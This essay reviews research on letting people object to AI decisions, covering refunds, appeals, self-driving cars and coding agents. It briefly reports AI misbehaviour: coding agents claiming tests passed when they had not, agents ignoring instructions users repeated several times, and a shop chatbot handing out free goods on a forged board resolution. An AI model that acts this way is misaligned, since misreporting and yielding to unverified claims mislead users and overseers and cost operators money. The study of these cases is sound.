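A shop that can look up when a parcel arrived does not have to judge whether the customer sounds honest. Suppose records correctly settle half of the objections in the invented example, and the system handles the rest as before, accepting 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It then fixes 54 errors and introduces 27 new ones, so the total falls to 73 instead of rising to 106, even though the model is no better at judging people.

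The agent needs evidence from a source the person objecting does not control. The fake board resolution came from the people who wanted the free goods. A photograph of a receipt has the same weakness, but the agent can use it to find the shop's own payment record, which the person does not control, and pay only if the two match.

Sensors can play the same role in a car, for example when a passenger says the lane ahead is closed. But the system that checks the objection should not share the fault that caused the mistake. The software in Slade's Waymo might have missed the roadworks again on a second check. A report from another car or the highway authority would be a better check.

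Lee's results suggest that a bare "Are you sure?" can be worth a full second check, even though it gives the agent nothing to look up. After that check, the agent could refuse to reopen the question until the customer adds a fact or an argument. The customer would still benefit from the agent reconsidering, but the tenth repetition would be no more effective than the second. The surrounding software has to enforce this limit, because an instruction to the model made no measurable difference in Lee's test.

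Some objections are impossible to verify. A passenger who feels sick cannot prove it, and a loan applicant may agree with every entry in her file but think the lending rule is unfair to parents. In these cases, the harm a mistake would do is a better guide to how the system should respond. A car can drive more gently on the passenger's word, because a false claim would only add a few minutes to the trip. A bank has more to lose from changing its lending rule, so its staff should make that decision.

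Asking for proof can also become a way to resist people who are right. A benefits claimant may have lost her payslip, and a landlord may never have given his tenant a rent receipt. If the agency can get the figure from the employer or the tax office, it should do so before refusing because the paper is missing.

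## Does being heard change trust and the sense of fairness?

People whose objections fail may still feel better treated because someone listened. Supporters of hearing people before a decision is made count this as a benefit in itself, and operators may hope it keeps customers. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by asking people to rate a decision or the system that made it.

Studies measure three things that are easy to confuse. Trust is the expectation that a system will do its job well. Perceived fairness is a judgment about how it reached a decision or what it decided. Willingness to use the system again also depends on the price and the alternatives. A Waymo rider may trust the car not to crash, think it unfair that she can't ask for a different street, and still book again because a taxi costs more. A benefits claimant doesn't have that choice, because she has to deal with the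 same agency next year whatever she thinks of it.

### Speaking after the decision

The best-known experiment on the timing of a hearing did not involve AI. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a target number of class schedules to draw up. One group could comment on the target before the experimenter set it. A second could comment only afterwards, when their views could no longer change it. A third had no say.

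The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, and those who had no say rated it least fair. The second group's ratings fell in between, although nothing they said could affect their target.

This supports hearing people before a decision, and it suggests a later hearing is better than none. It also means people may consider a procedure fairer because of a conversation that could not have helped them. An operator that looks only at the ratings might conclude that it can save money by listening and changing nothing.

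Psychologists disagree about why having a say has this effect. One explanation is that people value it because it may get them what they want. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found some support for this. When everyone had a say before a competition, people became more confident of winning. But that confidence accounted for only part of the effect on their sense of fairness, so people also seem to value a say for other reasons.

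This confidence can lead to disappointment later. Suppose four people compete for one prize, and each puts their own chance at 25%. If speaking raises every estimate to 40%, the estimates add up to 160%, and three people will still lose, with higher hopes than they had before. A chatbot that invites a customer to explain her case may raise her hopes in the same way.

In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. If this holds for AI systems, a visible way to object could matter to many people who never use it.

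MacCoun (2005) counted more than 600 articles on fair procedures published since an influential review in 1988. But the authority in these studies is usually a person or an institution such as a court. The students in the 1990 experiment could assume that the experimenter understood them, but a customer might not make the same assumption about a chatbot.

### When the chance to appeal makes no difference

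The clearest negative result comes from social media. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on automated decisions that went against users. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were and how much control they felt.

None of the appeals improved any of these ratings, possibly because a reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot address everything people complained about. In their written appeals, people disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

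A right to appeal did help in a later experiment, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The 267 participants each read about a fictional process for approving either home loans or holiday loans. The descriptions varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human checked for mistakes and whether the applicant could contest the decision.

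The right to contest a loan decision made people rate the procedure as fairer, and explanations improved their ratings of the information the applicant received. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate overall fairness higher. There was no evidence that human oversight made a difference, or that it mattered whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

Even with an appeal, people could give low ratings to the applicant's chance to express her views and influence the result. They apparently thought an appeal made the process fairer, but doubted that it gave her much power.

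The two experiments may have produced different results because Yurrita Semperena and colleagues told people that a right to contest existed, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues had people write appeals. Reading about a right may make a process sound fair, while using it may remind people how little they can change. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also covered different kinds of decision and asked different questions.

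To learn whether being heard in an appeal matters in itself, researchers also have to compare people who received the same result, because people tend to rate a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. Suppose every applicant who is refused a loan rates the process at 3 out of 7. The bank then introduces an appeal, and 30% of these applicants win and raise their rating to 6, while the rest lose and stay at 3. The average rises to 3.9, even though being heard did not raise the ratings of those who lost.

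Reports from people who have used real appeals are not encouraging. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) studied users who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. They faced barriers to getting their content back through the platforms' automated appeals. These users had strong reasons to be dissatisfied and do not represent everyone who appeals, but they had more at stake than people who rate an imaginary loan.

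For her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) asked ordinary users in workshops to design a better process. They wanted someone to represent them, help making their argument, easier access to the process and more compassion from the platform, almost none of which a form with a text box provides.

### Who should listen

People generally want a human to review a machine's decision. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review procedures that differed in who conducted the review, whether the person affected could take part and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result, and they considered a human review in which they could participate the fairest.

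These preferences conflict in practice, since a human who listens to everyone takes longer than software does. People choosing between the procedures had to weigh one benefit against another. Many real customers have no such choice, because the operator offers only one kind of review, either fast and automated or slow and human.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they think humans are easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly.

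If this explanation is right, the preference is weak evidence of who makes better decisions. A customer who hopes to persuade a clerk to give her a refund would prefer the clerk whether or not she deserved the refund. The preference could also change as people learn that chatbots give in too. For example, someone who has heard about the free goods in Anthropic's shop may well prefer to argue with an AI.

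Other people want a human because they expect more understanding. A qualitative study in four countries, *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), found that people thought algorithmic decision-making was less flexible and compassionate. Organisations often introduce algorithms to treat everyone alike, but people who want their circumstances considered may find that consistency cold.

The loan experiment found the same conflict. Adding human oversight could make the process seem less consistent and more biased, which may have cancelled out the advantages of oversight. Participants wanted the bank to consider personal circumstances and also to follow a standard procedure based on facts.

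Later research by the same lead author did find a benefit from human involvement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined how different combinations of people and software affect perceived fairness. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that human intervention improved people's ratings. The ratings also depended on who the human was, what kind of model the organisation used and where its data came from.

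The change from no evidence of an effect to a positive one may reflect what people learned about the human reviewer. "A person checks for mistakes" could describe an expert who reads the whole file or a clerk who clicks "approve" every few seconds. An operator who wants credit for human review may therefore have to explain who does the review and what that person can change.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that an Amsterdam system had flagged them for illegal holiday rental. When someone reported an address, the system would calculate the probability of an illegal rental there. The researchers asked participants what they would contest, how, and what information they would need.

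The participants wanted to discuss the explanation with officials or outside advisers rather than argue alone. They also wanted support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible for each part of the decision. A stop button or a chat window offers much less than this. But the interviews were about an accusation that could be serious, and people with a minor problem, such as a late parcel, probably do not want a legal adviser.

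### Letting people adjust the result

A small amount of real control may make people more willing to use a system than a long explanation would. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, and people could earn more by being accurate. They chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was imperfect.

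People were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts. They also forecast better, because they used the model more and could not change its forecasts enough to make them much worse. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by 10 percentiles or by only 2, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily a lot.

Being able to make adjustments also made people more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more willing to use a model for later forecasts. This is the strongest evidence that letting people correct a machine affects what they do as well as how they rate it.

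Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 and again found that people used an algorithm more if they could slightly change its output. Letting them influence its input increased use much less. A passenger may likewise care more about being able to move the drop-off point by 20 metres than about entering her preferences before the ride.

However, the people in these experiments were choosing a tool for their own work. A loan applicant can't decide whether the bank uses its model, and the bank has good reason not to let her adjust her score. The findings apply most directly to passengers and to people who give tasks to agents. They also fit the safety argument for limited control, since an operator could gain much of the benefit by offering riders a few safe choices.

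### Passengers and talking cars

Research on passengers has focused on what the car should tell them. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people wearing virtual reality headsets rode in a simulated self-driving car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. One version of the car's assistant spoke immediately whenever something happened, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

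Passengers found the second version more appropriate and much less intrusive, but they did not trust it more. That is sensible, because the car drove the same way in both cases and so gave them no new evidence about its driving.

The study also shows why researchers should not use one rating to stand for another. Ratings of how annoying the assistant was clearly improved, but ratings of trust did not.

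In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people on real roads in a van that simulated a self-driving vehicle. A human drove it without interacting with them. The passengers began with high "faith" in such vehicles, but wanted information during the ride before they would trust them. They also wanted some control, and preferred speech to vibrations and other tactile signals.

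Without a spoken channel, these passengers may be unable to object at all. A blind rider cannot see an on-screen arrow for a left turn, so she needs to hear about the turn early enough to say that the street is closed. The study used small groups, which showed what such passengers want but not how much a chance to object would change their trust. The researchers also showed participants a promotional Waymo video beforehand, which may have contributed to their initial trust.

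Passengers could not change the driving in either experiment, so the results apply more to an assistant like Gemini in a Waymo, which cannot alter the route, than to a car that acts on what passengers say.

### Trust after a mistake

Objections often follow a mistake, so what the system does next also affects trust. Researchers have studied this mainly with robots. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot in a simulated office evacuation after it made a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people a further reason to trust it. Each approach could restore trust if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

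An immediate apology from a car that has missed a turn might therefore do little to restore the passenger's trust. She needs a reason to rely on the car at the next junction, and a message such as "I've marked that street as closed and will take the next one" gives her that reason, provided it is true.

What a robot says after a mistake does much less to repair trust when the mistakes continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each one, it apologised, explained, promised to improve or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, while denials worked worst.

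In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger, Adam and colleagues let people take advice from a human or an algorithm that made errors. People relied on the algorithm less once they were familiar with its errors, but this effect disappeared when the algorithm showed that it could learn.

That algorithm improved without anyone objecting to its advice, so the experiment does not show what happens when a person corrects a system herself. Her correction could reasonably increase her trust because the system responded, or reduce it because she had to point out something obvious. A rider who gets a Waymo out of a closed lane by speaking to it learns that it responds to passengers but can also miss a row of traffic cones.

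A correction also has to be visible to affect trust. Passengers notice when a car changes lanes, but a bank customer cannot tell whether the bank has corrected her file unless it shows her the new entry.

### Channels that only reassure

If people feel better after speaking, an operator could offer them a channel that does nothing. Some pedestrian-crossing buttons, for example, already have no effect on the lights. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a control satisfies people.

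In an earlier experiment, a slider that claimed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity raised people's satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, even when it only shuffled the posts. Hsu and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 762 American adults browsed a feed for a minute with a working control, a fake one or none. Offering a control raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points, and the true effect could have been zero. Smaller follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users gave similar results.

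One reason is that only 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, so giving the slider to 100 people would make only about one more of them feel in control. People who left it alone showed no sign of being more satisfied. In *Action or opportunity*, by contrast, the mere chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer. An unused option may matter more to people when someone is deciding about them than when they are reading for fun.

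The result eases the worry about empty channels but does not remove it. Much less is at stake in a minute with a Twitter feed than in a refused loan, and the students in the 1990 experiment did rate a procedure as fairer after speaking, even when it changed nothing. A fluent chatbot may also be more convincing than a slider, because it can rephrase a customer's complaint and thank her for raising it, making her feel heard without changing the decision.

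The harm is easy to miss in satisfaction scores. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds, 300 customers appeal, and human reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed refusals. The company then adds a sympathetic chatbot that cannot change any decision, and only 200 customers appeal. At the same reversal rate, reviewers correct 160 refusals instead of 240, so 80 more customers lose money they are owed, even though the company's average rating may rise.

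False controls can also cost the operator money. Facebook offered settings that appeared to limit the sharing of people's data to their friends, but it still shared the data with apps those friends used. Hsu and colleagues note that a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

A channel can give people good reason to feel reassured. For example, a passenger may feel calmer after hearing that the car has slowed down for a cyclist. The reassurance is misleading if she would feel just as calm had the car not seen the cyclist. An operator can check for this by comparing trust with results. If customers with good objections trust the system no more than customers with bad ones, even after it has dealt with both, their trust probably reflects its tone. Publishing the share of objections that change a decision would also help customers judge whether objecting is worth their time.

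### What a direct test would require

Few studies look at objections made while a system is still deciding. Leofante and colleagues found that most research treats contesting as something people do after a decision. Interviewees discussed the Amsterdam rental system before it was in use, the loan process was fictional, and Are's study covered people whose posts or accounts were already gone. The passengers in *When2Talk* experienced decisions as they happened, but only the car could speak about them.

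A robotaxi company could test this more directly by letting a randomly chosen half of its riders ask for a different street. It could then ask all riders separate questions about trust and fairness, and record whether they book again. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in repeat bookings from 60% to 62% would take about 9,300 riders in each group, which a company with thousands of cars could reach quickly.

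However, most riders would not want to object on a given trip, so their answers would hide the effect on those who did. The company would need to give both groups the same button for reporting a route problem. In one group, the button would let riders ask for a different street. In the other, it would only record their complaint, with a clear message that the car would not act on it. Researchers could then compare riders who had all wanted to object, including those whose request the car had to refuse.

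## Does objecting in the moment correct errors?

A customer can feel fairly treated and still be wrongly refused a refund. To find out whether objections improve decisions, researchers have to compare similar decisions made with and without objections, and they need a way to tell which decisions were right. Most of the available evidence meets only one of these conditions.

### Takeovers in a car that listens

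For cars, the most direct evidence comes from a small road test described in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Seven people aged 23 to 30 rode in a Lexus on a test track while it accelerated, changed lanes and turned. They told the car how they wanted it to drive, and a model that takes in words and camera images adjusted the car's steering and acceleration settings. They could also give feedback after a trip, which the system stored and used later. For each instruction, participants made one trip with this system and one with the default settings, without knowing which was which.

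| Wording of the instruction | Takeovers, default settings | Takeovers, listening system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as "speed up" | 19.44% | 5.56% |
| Moderately direct | 12.12% | 6.06% |
| Indirect, such as "I am in an urgent situation" | 36.11% | 8.33% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 takeovers in 105 trips on the default settings and 7 in 105 with the listening system. But the default system ignored instructions, so someone who had asked it to hurry had a reason to take over even if it was driving well. A takeover in this test therefore shows that a person disliked the driving, not necessarily that the system made a mistake.

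Other measurements from the same project show no clear gain in safety. During lane changes, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed) was 2.15 seconds with the listening system and 2.44 seconds with the default settings. During acceleration, the times were almost equal.

The system also could not have used a warning about the road, because separate software chose the car's path and the model changed only how the car followed it. If a passenger had said "that lane is closed", the car might have driven more gently, but it would not have avoided the lane in response.

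Passengers can also make the driving worse. In simulation, one version of Jev-AD obeyed a request to move left and crashed. Nobody knows how often this would happen on real roads, or whether passengers would prevent more crashes than they caused. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake in 1 ride out of 100,000 and spoken objections would halve that rate. A company would need about 4.7 million rides with the feature and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. It could get some evidence sooner by measuring more common events, such as hard braking after a passenger speaks.

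### Editing the plan and correcting the work

Agents are easier to test because many tasks have a known correct result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an agent that wrote and then carried out plans for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. The researchers randomly assigned whether people could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions while it carried out the plan, do both or do neither.

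The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Neither | Correct the work | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Task 4: correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Task 6: correct plan, but the agent often carried it out wrongly | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the first task, the plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent left out one of the transactions. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few succeeded. In the fourth task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. In the sixth, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who could correct the agent as it worked did much better.

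Averaged over the six tasks, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Objecting helped when there was an error that people could find, but did harm when there was none. The earlier example showed the same trade-off between errors fixed and errors made, but this result comes from real people.

People often failed to notice errors. In the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of each group distrusted the plan. A wrong itinerary on the screen may be easier to spot than a missing step in a list, which would explain why correcting the work helped in the sixth task. If so, an agent should ask about a specific choice ("This one leaves on Tuesday. Is that right?") instead of inviting users to improve the whole plan. The evidence for this comes from one task with an old model, GPT-3.5, and from paid participants who were not booking trips of their own.

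The benefits look much larger when every correction is right. Zou and colleagues ran the same web tasks with and without a message that added a missing detail. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent completed 70 of 165 tasks only with the message, and 1 only without it.

Mistral Large 3, a weaker model, gained 27 tasks and lost 5. The researchers made sure every message was accurate and necessary, so these figures show what an agent can do with a good correction. They don't cover cases where users are mistaken, as they sometimes were in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

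### How often people interrupt coding agents

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without any approvals more often. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and people who have completed about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

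Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means a low interruption rate can go with close supervision. But people who dislike the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so the two groups may differ in more than experience.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so finding misunderstandings was mostly left to users.

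Interruptions were common in the 50 sessions rated least successful, but this does not show that interrupting made the work worse. Users may have interrupted because the agent was already failing, and a session that ends early gets a low rating because it produced little. If a developer stops an agent that is about to delete the wrong folder, the session may look like a failure even though stopping it was right.

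Another set of records seems to show that errors get fixed because users object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions. The conversations showed a fix for only 9.33% of these breakdowns. Of those fixes, 91.49% came after the user pushed back, 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself, and the rest came from the user taking over the work.

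However, Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the user had complained about it or corrected it, so they generally left out mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. The 91.49% is therefore weak evidence of how many errors agents would fix if users stayed silent. The low share of visible fixes is also hard to interpret, because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

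The records are better evidence of what objections fail to achieve. Some agents kept breaking an instruction after the user had repeated it several times. When a session had a breakdown, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. This difference may arise because some projects are harder, and the agent may also lose corrections when a conversation ends.

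In 23% of the breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests had passed. This figure includes only the cases users discovered, and a user who believes a false report has no reason to object.

### Warnings before a post goes up

Social media companies have run much larger randomized experiments with real users. In most of them, the software questions the user and the user decides, which is the reverse of a person objecting to an AI's decision. The experiments still show what people do when they have a few seconds to reconsider before posting.

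Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, studied 219,052 Twitter users for six weeks. When a user in one half tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive, Twitter showed them a prompt with the text and let them send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Compared with the other half, they sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, with no clear change in their total number of replies. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive, but 23 were essentially unchanged, 18 only disguised a swear word and 3 were worse. People became more likely to ignore the prompt as they saw it more often.

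Before the experiment, human annotators judged that 5% of the replies that would trigger the prompt were not toxic. At that rate, about 10,600 of the 212,848 replies flagged in the prompted group were false alarms. The users who wrote them could overrule the classifier with one tap, but would have had to appeal if Twitter had removed the replies automatically.

Reddit went further and let people fix posts that it would otherwise have blocked. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of 97,616 users in 33 communities to have software check each draft against rules written by the community's moderators, such as requiring every title to end with a question mark. The software could show a message or prevent the user from posting until the draft complied.

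Users with this guidance submitted 13% fewer posts than users without it, but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%, while removals by human moderators did not clearly change. Guidance therefore seems to work best for errors that a simple rule can describe.

It also gave users no way to tell Reddit that a rule was wrong. Some of the missing 13% may have been good posts whose authors gave up because the software misclassified them, so fewer removals do not necessarily mean fewer errors.

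*Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) lists similar field experiments on other platforms. Reminders of the rules reduced harmful behaviour on Nextdoor and Facebook, and OpenWeb, which runs comment sections, tested a prompt like Twitter's.

None of this tests the earlier suggestion that a platform should ask authors for a sentence of context before it removes their posts. To test it, a platform could ask a random half of authors for that context, then have moderators judge whether the final decisions were right without knowing which authors had been asked.

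### Reversals and error rates

Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act come after the decision, but they show how often review changes it. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in two years. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up figures from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved.

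People choose which decisions to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal the bad ones, so reversal rates of 30% or 39% don't mean that platforms get that share of all their decisions wrong. Two hypothetical platforms, each with 100,000 removals, show how misleading the reversal rate can be. Of the removals that are appealed, reviewers on both platforms reverse 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

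| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong removals that authors appeal | 2,000 (40%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Right removals that authors appeal | 3,800 (4%) | 3,800 (4.75%) |
| Removals reversed | 1,790 | 1,790 |
| Reversal rate | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong removals that remain | 3,400 | 18,400 |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is the same because most of its users do not appeal. A platform or regulator would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones, to find the error rate.

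The way organisations count appeals also affects the rate. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports that it approved 42% of appeals from users, rejected 48% and classed 10% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, the approval rate is 47%.

Outside dispute bodies cannot always see the post they are asked to judge. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But about two-thirds of those reversals were default decisions, made without reviewing the post. It reviewed the post and disagreed with the platform in only about a quarter of all its decisions.

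RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026 but could review the content in just under 3,000. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of those cases. That rate is a better measure of how often disputed decisions withstand review, though it still covers only people who persisted until they reached an outside body.

These figures show that platforms reverse millions of decisions after complaints, but not how many of those mistakes they would have avoided by asking the author before deciding. Some reversals may depend on context that only the author could supply, while others may need only a more careful reviewer.

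### Who gets to object

If some people object more readily than others, even a system that judges every objection fairly will treat them unequally. Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. People in the first group object to 60% of the wrong decisions and people in the second to 20%, and the system corrects 80% of the errors they point out. Both groups started with 100 errors, but the first is left with 52 and the second with 84.

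People do differ in this way. Women ask for exceptions less often than men, as the first section noted, and many of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* could not write effectively. Submissions to the Australian government's consultation on AI ethics also recognised that people differ in their ability to contest a decision, according to Pursuit (2021).

Knowledge of the subject matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. When sessions ran into trouble, novices still reached a success that Anthropic could verify in 4% of them, and experts did in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

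Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows which rules a program must apply can count as an expert without being able to write code. The comparison is slightly circular, because Anthropic's software rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Still, people who understand a task are likely to be better at noticing when an agent gets it wrong.

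Very short decision windows probably widen these differences. If passengers have seven seconds to stop a turn, someone who stammers or is speaking a second language may need all seven just to say the sentence. A blind passenger first has to listen to the announcement, and if that takes three seconds, only four are left to object.

A faster signal would not necessarily help. When Ma and colleagues let blind and low-vision people try six kinds of touch signal, including vibration and warmth, participants found little use for cues whose meaning was unclear. The paper cites an earlier study in which passengers had to work hard to memorise vibration patterns. Announcing turns earlier would help more people, as would a stop button they can find by touch.

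Evidence on differences between languages is limited. The Twitter experiment covered only English, and Katsaros and colleagues warn that both the classifier and the users might behave differently elsewhere. Euronews (2026) reports that complaints to Appeals Centre Europe about hate speech came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy. People in those countries may see more hate speech, or may just be more likely to have heard of the centre.

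Operators can reduce the inequality by responding to a successful objection with a correction for everyone who has the same problem. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set students' grades in the United Kingdom, and students had no appeals process. After protests, the authorities replaced its grades with teachers' assessments, as Pursuit recounts. This also helped students who had never complained. Similarly, a bank that discovers a wrong income figure in one applicant's file could check the other files for the same error instead of waiting for each applicant to find it.

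### Errors that fall on other people

The person who can object to a mistake is often not the person harmed by it. Someone whose post is wrongly removed has good reason to complain. But when a platform wrongly leaves up a threat, its author has no reason to object, and the target may not know the post exists.

Appeals Centre Europe also hears disputes about posts that platforms have left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Euronews reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. People chose which cases to bring, so this is not an error rate either. But these reversals show that a platform cannot find all its mistakes by asking authors whether they disagree with a removal.

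Prompting people before they post can slightly reduce offensive responses from users who received no prompt. In the Twitter experiment, 2.9% of other users' responses to flagged replies were offensive when the reply's author was in the prompted group, compared with 3.1% when the author was not.

A coding agent's mistakes can harm anyone who later uses the software. Baumann and colleagues compared code from sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of it with code from sessions in which humans wrote it all. A scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code and 0.12 in the human-written code. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that users object to problems they can see, such as a button that does not work, and miss security flaws that put other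 people at risk.

Serious damage was rare in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Only 11 breakdowns were hard to reverse, but 5 of these affected systems outside the project. A user may spot a harmful action in time, but the people who depend on those outside systems aren't part of the conversation. To protect them without relying on the user, developers can use software to scan each change for security flaws and can require approval before the agent publishes anything.
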